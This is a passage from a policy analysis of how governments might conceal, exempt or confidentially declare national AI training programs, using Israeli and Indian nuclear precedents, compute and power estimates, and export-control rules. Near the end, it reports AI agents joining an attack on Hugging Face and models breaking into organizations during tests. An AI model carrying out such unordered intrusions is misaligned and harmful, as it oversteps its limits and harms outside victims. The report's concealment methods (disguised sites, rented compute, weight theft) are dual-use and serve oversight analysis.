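A serious national program would need something much bigger, such as a site that draws 100 megawatts. If cooling and other overheads take about a sixth of that, 83 megawatts remain for the computers. Nvidia's GB200 rack holds 72 accelerators, the specialized chips that train and run AI models, and draws about 120 kilowatts. The site could power about 690 racks, or roughly 50,000 accelerators. Each does about two and a half times the work of an H100, so the site would match about 125,000 H100s. If it used H100s instead, at about 1.3 kilowatts each including their share of the server,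 it could power about 64,000. Newer racks draw more power, so fewer of their chips would fit, but those chips would do more work.

Scher and colleagues assume about 10^15 operations a second per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the GB200 site would pass their limit of 10^24 operations in a little over two hours and reach 10^26 in about nine days. The assumed rate is optimistic, so a real run might take twice as long.

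**Purchases.** At 2025 prices, 64,000 H100s would cost about $2 billion. Very few companies make such chips, and they know their large customers. But Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and even 100,000 is more than this site would need. A country that makes its own chips could avoid foreign sales records.

The site's electricity use is harder to disguise. The site would use about as much electricity as 80,000 American homes, and would need a substation and high-voltage lines that even commercial satellites can photograph. Burying the lines would take a long time, and the digging would be visible in satellite images.

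Nearly all of the 100 megawatts ends up as heat, so the site would need rows of cooling equipment and would show up in infrared images. The best disguise might be an old aluminum smelter, which already has the power lines. Scher and colleagues propose inspecting smelters for that reason, but without an agreement nobody could insist on a visit. A government could also put the computers deep underground, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would make construction take three to five times as long.

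Builders, electricians, cooling engineers and AI researchers would all know something about a secret national AI program. The most important researchers probably number only in the hundreds worldwide, so rivals might notice if several of them stopped publishing and moved to the same city.

Foreign intelligence agencies would therefore probably find the site and could estimate its size from its power supply. They would have much more trouble working out its purpose, because a secret government training run looks the same from above as a company's chatbot service. The United States had a similar problem with Dimona. A government could also do its secret work inside a known commercial data center, leaving no new building to find.

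### Programs without a site of their own

A program that rents computing power may use chips in another country, and their owner may not know what it is training. The new American rule addresses this by requiring a license when a data center provides companies from the restricted countries with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance," a measure of chip speed. That equals about 750 H100s. The count includes linked data centers and access through intermediaries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If a data center refuses to provide information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use, according to Katten.

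The rule still allows a lot of computation. At Scher and colleagues' rate, 750 H100s could reach 10^24 operations in about 15 days. More importantly, the data center rule applies only to customers from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 other countries, so a government outside that group could rent far more chips without triggering it.

Distributed training divides a run among many small groups of chips in different places. A group of 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10^24 operations alone, but a hundred such groups could in principle do it in about a week. In practice, slow connections between sites waste much of that computing power. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better distributed training methods because success would undermine their whole verification system.

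A government can also skip training by copying the weights, the numbers that make up a finished model. Copying them has no nuclear parallel, since a country that steals a bomb design still has to produce the plutonium. A government can download the weights if the developer has published them, or steal them. Hendrycks and colleagues think that spying on most AI companies would take only an unknown flaw in their phones or messaging software. The November rule also removed an American export control on model weights, which the government had never enforced. A copied model still needs chips to run on, but checking that nobody is using it for forbidden work is harder than detecting a large training run.

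Better algorithms reduce the computing needed to train a model of a given ability, by two-thirds every year according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. If that continued for three years, training that now needs a 100-megawatt site would need less than 4 megawatts, even without better chips, and the site could pass for a modest office complex or factory. A program that aimed only to match today's models would therefore become easier to hide each year, while one trying to stay at the frontier would probably still need a conspicuous site.

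### What a state might leave undeclared

Governments can conceal different parts of an AI program, and each part leaves different evidence.

| Undeclared | What the government might do | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Deny having a program while training models in rented or commercial data centers | Staff, payments and checks on data center customers |
| Scale | Admit to a program but understate its computing power | Power use, satellite images and chip sales |
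| Purpose | Present a military program as scientific research | Staff, or inspectors with access to the code and data |
| Capability | Describe the program but not what its best models can do | Leaks, outside testing or use of the models in operations |

An AI program is undeclared, as the term is used here, if the government hides its existence, scale or purpose. If the government hides only the program's capabilities, the program still counts as acknowledged, because the government has said that it exists and broadly what it is for. Israel's early nuclear program was undeclared in purpose, because the government admitted to the Dimona reactor but not to the weapons work.

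The purpose of an AI program would be especially hard to establish, because the same model can write software and plan cyberattacks. Under the draft treaty, anyone who exceeds its limits without authorization is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so enforcers would not have to prove purpose. That would simplify enforcement, but a university that exceeded the limits through carelessness would be treated like a secret weapons program.

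Some secrecy about capability is already normal, even in countries that discuss AI openly. In June 2026 the White House ordered a voluntary framework for federal review of frontier AI systems. It had not published the framework by 9 September, when a coalition of advocacy groups asked for its release in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Capability is also the only item in the table that a government may accidentally leave undeclared, since developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

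## Which model would fit undeclared and acknowledged AI programs?

Neither model fits AI programs well at present. Governments could stay silent about an undeclared program for a while, but this would be riskier than their silence about Israel, because an AI system can harm outsiders before anyone admits that it exists. They could formally exempt an acknowledged program only if they first adopted a limit on AI training, and they have not. Confidential declaration would suit both kinds of program better. A government would report its program to an inspector or a few other governments, but not to the public.

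The application of the Israeli and Indian cases to AI is this report's own analysis, since there is little published work to draw on. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that take lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorted them into four areas: the early control of a new technology, strategy between rivals, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. How to treat a state that stays outside the rules is not one of the four.

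### What each model needs

| Model | Condition | Nuclear case | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | A line whose crossing others can see | A nuclear test | No agreed equivalent |
| Silence | Few parties | Nixon, Meir and a few aides | Governments, chip makers, data center operators and developers |
| Silence | A beneficiary that can keep quiet | Israel censored its press and had nothing to sell | Harder, because a model is worth little unused |
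| Exemption | An existing rule | Full-scope safeguards | Export controls on chips, but no limit on training |
| Exemption | Something valuable to grant | Reactors and uranium | Advanced chips |
| Exemption | A body entitled to grant it | Congress and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) | The US Commerce Department, for American chips only |
| Exemption | Permitted uses that inspectors can separate from the rest | India's civilian reactors | The same chips and models serve both |

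Israel could keep quiet about its nuclear weapons partly because they deterred its enemies without being shown, as Avner Cohen argued in a 2010 book described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Israel's Nuclear Ambiguity*. Other governments also made silence easier. Cohen wrote in a 2020 paper for the Institute for Security and Technology that neither friends nor enemies had pressed Israel to state its nuclear status publicly. Egypt pressed it to join the treaty, which is a different demand. A government gets much less from a hidden AI model, because to benefit it has to use the model in its ministries, companies or armed forces, where many people will know about it.

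The last condition in the table comes from India's separation plan. Exporters could sell fuel for a power reactor because inspectors could check that the fuel stayed there. According to Hatz, one of the works she reviewed similarly argues that AI agreements will need better ways to tell civilian systems from military ones. Until those exist, an exemption for "peaceful" AI would be very hard to police.

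### An undeclared program, found by a friend

In a hypothetical case, the government of a middle power, which *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, decides to train a frontier model in secret. A state telecom company buys chips equivalent to 20,000 Nvidia H100s and installs them in what it presents as an ordinary cloud data center. Based on the figures in Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the site would draw about 20 megawatts, so satellites could probably identify it as a data center. Its purpose stays hidden until an engineer tells a friendly intelligence service that the government plans a training run of 10^26 operations. At the optimistic rate that Scher and colleagues assume, the run would take about two months.

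The friend must first decide whether to press the government to stop. In Carnegie and Carson's account, silence makes sense only if pressure would fail. If the program still needs chips, software or engineers from the friend's companies, pressure could work, as it did on South Korea in 1975. The friend could also offer guaranteed access to its own best models. Some analysts would advise the middle power to accept. The study of middle powers summarizes one such argument, from Leicht, that pursuing AI sovereignty leaves these states on a "permanent periphery."

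If a middle power has already installed the chips and will not stop, a friendly state might choose to keep quiet about the program. The middle power would promise not to announce or release the model, or use it against other countries. In return, the friendly state would keep its intelligence to itself and stop asking questions. Nixon knew what a nuclear weapon did, but here neither side could say exactly what it was agreeing to hide, because nobody could be sure what the model would do.

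The chip maker, the telecom company, the electricity supplier and the researchers would each know part of the secret, and the friend's export officials might too. If the telecom company had obtained its chips under a license for civilian use, those officials might have to decide whether it had broken the terms. An official finding that it had could force the friend to act, as such a finding could under the American aid laws. Israel's secret leaked within a year of the Nixon–Meir meeting, even though far fewer outsiders had been involved in that program.

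A leak, a defection or a cyberattack that the victim traced to the model could end the arrangement. It is at least as likely to end because better models appear elsewhere within a year or so, and the government wants 100,000 more chips and has to tell someone what they are for.

The friend could not give this program a formal exemption without revealing it. It could offer a license for more chips in exchange for a public declaration, but the program would then be acknowledged.

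### An acknowledged program above the limit

In the second case, governments have agreed on a limit, and a state outside the agreement announces that it will exceed it. The proposed limits in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey vary widely. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit those above 10^25, and two other proposals set the limit at 10^27. In this example, the limit is 10^25 operations and the state wants to train a national model with 10^26. It offers to admit inspectors and asks to buy 50,000 chips.

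A formal exemption requires a body with the authority to grant it. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, that would presumably be the American-Chinese Executive Council. A country friendly to the United States would need China's consent, and China could ask for an exemption for one of its own friends in return. The NSG had 45 members when it exempted India, but only one of them was campaigning for an exception.

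The council would also have to give a reason that applied to this state and few others. That was easier with nuclear weapons, because most countries did not want them. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* attributes the small number of nuclear-armed states mainly to the many governments that weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against the bomb. Few governments would decide against better AI, so a reason such as "a democracy with a good safety record" could lead dozens of states to apply.

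The scope of the exemption matters even more, because a permission measured in operations allows a more capable model each year. If better algorithms keep cutting the computing needed by two-thirds a year, matching the exempted model after *t* years would take 10^26 / 3^*t* operations. That figure drops to 10^25, the general limit, in a little over two years, when any state could legally train an equally capable model.

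If governments lowered the limit at the same pace to prevent this, a state's standing permission for 10^26 would rise from ten times the limit to ninety times in two years. Exempting a single run, with an expiry date, would be safer.

The exemption would also need written grounds for ending it, like the Atomic Energy Act's criteria for terminating nuclear cooperation (Congressional Research Service, *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, 2026). An AI exporter could demand its chips back, as the United States can with nuclear exports, but the exempted state would keep the trained model. The most important condition would therefore be a promise not to publish or share the model's weights. If the state broke that promise, ending the exemption would not undo the damage.

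This exemption would be public, though inspectors could keep the model's design confidential. Keeping quiet about the whole program would not work, just as it could not have worked for India's after the 1998 tests. Friendly governments could still keep quiet about the program's scale by letting the state announce a national model without ever publishing the size of its training runs, and by not asking for that figure.

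### Does the obvious match hold?

Only acknowledged programs can receive a formal exemption, because no government can publish one for a program that officially does not exist. Silence is possible for an undeclared program, but it may not be wise. The middle power's program was most vulnerable when the friend discovered it, so silence at that point could have wasted the best chance to stop it.

Acknowledged AI programs have a different problem. They break no rule today, so they need no exemption, but they usually need hardware. In June 2026, the Carnegie Endowment described a supercomputer for India's national AI mission that Emirati investors will pay for. It will use American chips and operate under India's rules on data. India can acknowledge the project freely, but the project depends on whether the US government allows the chips to be exported.

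### What could replace the nuclear test?

AI has no line as clear as a nuclear explosion, which distant instruments can detect and people rarely dispute, apart from cases like the Vela flash.

Public release of a model comes closest to a clear line, because everyone would notice it. Like Rabin's definition of "introducing" nuclear weapons, a line drawn at release would separate having a capability from showing it. But a government could use an unreleased model to attack foreign networks or speed up its own AI research, and other states have more to fear from those uses than from a public chatbot. The line would mainly protect appearances, and it would reward a government for keeping its most capable systems away from outside testers.

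Military use is closer to what other states fear, but they would rarely see it. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) predicts that the most common applications will be commercial work and military uses other than weapons, such as helping commanders make decisions. Other states could not tell from outside whether a headquarters had consulted a model.

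A fixed limit on the size of training runs is the best line for a written exemption because it is precise. It is a poor one for tacit tolerance, since only inspectors or spies could tell that a state had crossed it. Developers can also improve a model after the main run, so Scher and colleagues add a separate limit of 10^23 operations for that later training. New ideas can make a limit outdated without warning by reducing the computing a model needs. According to an estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold, which equaled around two years of ordinary progress in one step.

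### Do chips give suppliers the leverage that fuel did?

Chips give suppliers less leverage than reactor fuel did. The reactors at Tarapur needed new fuel regularly, so the United States could hurt India by stopping shipments. A chip keeps working for years without further deliveries.

Recent chip sales to the Gulf show how much computing power one buyer can hold at once. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each (Soliman 2026, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*). If a GB300 does about two and a half times the work of an H100, as its predecessor does, either company could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about two weeks at Scher and colleagues' rate. A supplier that regretted the sale could refuse the next order but could not prevent that run.

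Renting out computing power through the cloud keeps more control with the supplier. In *America's AI Exports Program*, the Institute for Progress recommends that Washington count American-operated cloud services as a form of AI export. An American operator could cut off a customer immediately, which is closer to the power that nuclear fuel suppliers had. That power also gives governments that want independence a reason to refuse. The institute observes that countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria have strong incentives to hedge between Washington and Beijing.

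Chip suppliers could turn their leverage into an export rule. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modeled on Article III of the NPT, which makes safeguards a condition of nuclear exports. Members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to a state unless an international AI agency had found that state compliant with safeguards. They could later waive this condition for a favored country.

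The United States has already made one exception for a named country. A Commerce Department rule published on 14 July 2026 lifted restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to the UAE, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). This exception resembles India's, but a single department granted it, and the November rule partly reversed it four months later. The NSG decides by consensus, so it could not have reversed India's exemption so quickly.

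Analysts disagree about how long chips will remain scarce. AI Frontiers argues that AI has no input as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium, that smugglers already get around the controls, and that Chinese manufacturers may catch up. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the supply chain depends on one dominant manufacturer of advanced chips, three makers of fast memory and one maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and they think it is unlikely to become less concentrated in the coming years. Both views can be right if suppliers have strong leverage now and lose it later. Even now that leverage is incomplete, since by Koopmanschap and Barten's rough estimate about a million AI chips have no identifiable owner.

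Open-weight models, which anyone can download, reduce what the supplier has to offer. Scher and colleagues guessed in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, publish their weights, so a government content to be somewhat behind the frontier can skip the training run and get by with fewer and perhaps older chips. Suppliers will have much more influence over a state that wants to lead than over one that wants a good enough model for its army or intelligence service.

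### Objections to the nuclear comparison

AI Frontiers reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has held up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as an example for AI, and that Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have called for an agency on the same scale. Al Ramiah and colleagues count the NPT and the IAEA among the strongest precedents for binding rules on computing power. Hendrycks and colleagues drew on nuclear deterrence instead.

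A commentary in AI Frontiers rejects the comparison because AI lacks a scarce input, has uses throughout the economy, and gains strategic value gradually, whereas even a crude bomb transforms a country's position. This gradual gain is a strong reason not to copy either nuclear arrangement. The United States accommodated Israel and India once it believed they had, or nearly had, the bomb, and there may be no such moment with AI. Hatz replies to critics of the analogy that finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful, which is a good reason to study these cases but not to imitate them.

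The speed of AI progress makes the problem worse. The understanding with Israel has lasted 57 years partly because an Israeli weapon poses much the same problem now as it did in 1969. An agreement to overlook an AI program could be out of date within months, because the system could gain capabilities neither government had considered. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly predicts that deterrence by sabotage will be temporary because chips and algorithms keep improving. A published exemption can include a review date, but secret terms are harder to update because each new round of talks creates more documents and more people who know about the agreement.

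Private companies also own much of the technology. They built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023, while governments built two, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). Israel's government owned Dimona and could jail a technician who revealed its secrets. A government that relied on a private developer would need investors, customers and staff in several countries to keep quiet, and some of them might profit from an announcement.

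Accidents are the most serious objection to silence, because AI systems can carry out intrusions that nobody ordered. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to the evaluation group METR. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

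Both companies admitted what had happened. A government with an undeclared program would be tempted to deny a similar incident, and an ally that knew the truth would have to choose between warning the victims and protecting the secret. As far as anyone knows, Washington has never faced that choice in tolerating Israel's weapons.

### Confidential declaration

A government could instead declare its program in confidence. The best theoretical support comes from Carnegie and Carson's *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019). They argue that states often want to report another state's violations but hold back for fear of exposing how they found out, and that an international body able to keep secrets can obtain this information and act on it. Their book *Secrets in Global Governance* extends the argument to commercially sensitive information. Neither argument goes as far as expecting a state to report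 its own secret program. The state would need a reason to do so, such as a friendly state's threat to publish what it knows or an offer of chips.

The government would tell the inspector where its computers were, how powerful they were and what it was training, and other governments would receive only the inspector's conclusion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) proposes that inspectors exclude computers too weak for a large training run and then check that the rest are not being used for one. It uses this indirect test because people understand the dangers of AI too poorly to ban dangerous development directly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) suggests checking that data centers have no hidden rooms and asking suppliers for their records.

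In the middle power's case, the friend could make its silence conditional on a declaration. The government would also have to report any intrusion into outside systems, so that the inspector could warn the victims without naming the source. That would deal with the worst problem of tacit tolerance, provided the government reported honestly or the inspector could read the system's logs. The acknowledged program could combine a published exemption with a confidential annex on its training runs. In both cases the government could renew its declaration every six months to keep up with the technology. An inspector would also have less reason to avoid the facts than the US presidents who certified each year that Pakistan had no bomb.

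The American visits to Dimona failed, which suggests that an inspector would need the right to go wherever it asked and should not work for the friendly state. The inspector would also be a tempting target for spies. One historical study that Hatz reviewed found that Soviet spying had defeated the Manhattan Project's security, and another warned that secrecy can damage the trust that cooperation requires.

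The hardest question is whom a government should tell about its AI program. If it tells only friends, its rivals will see the same favoritism that Arab states see in the silence about Israel's nuclear weapons. Including a rival would make the inspector's assurances more believable, but a government that feared sabotage would be much less willing to tell that rival where its computers were.
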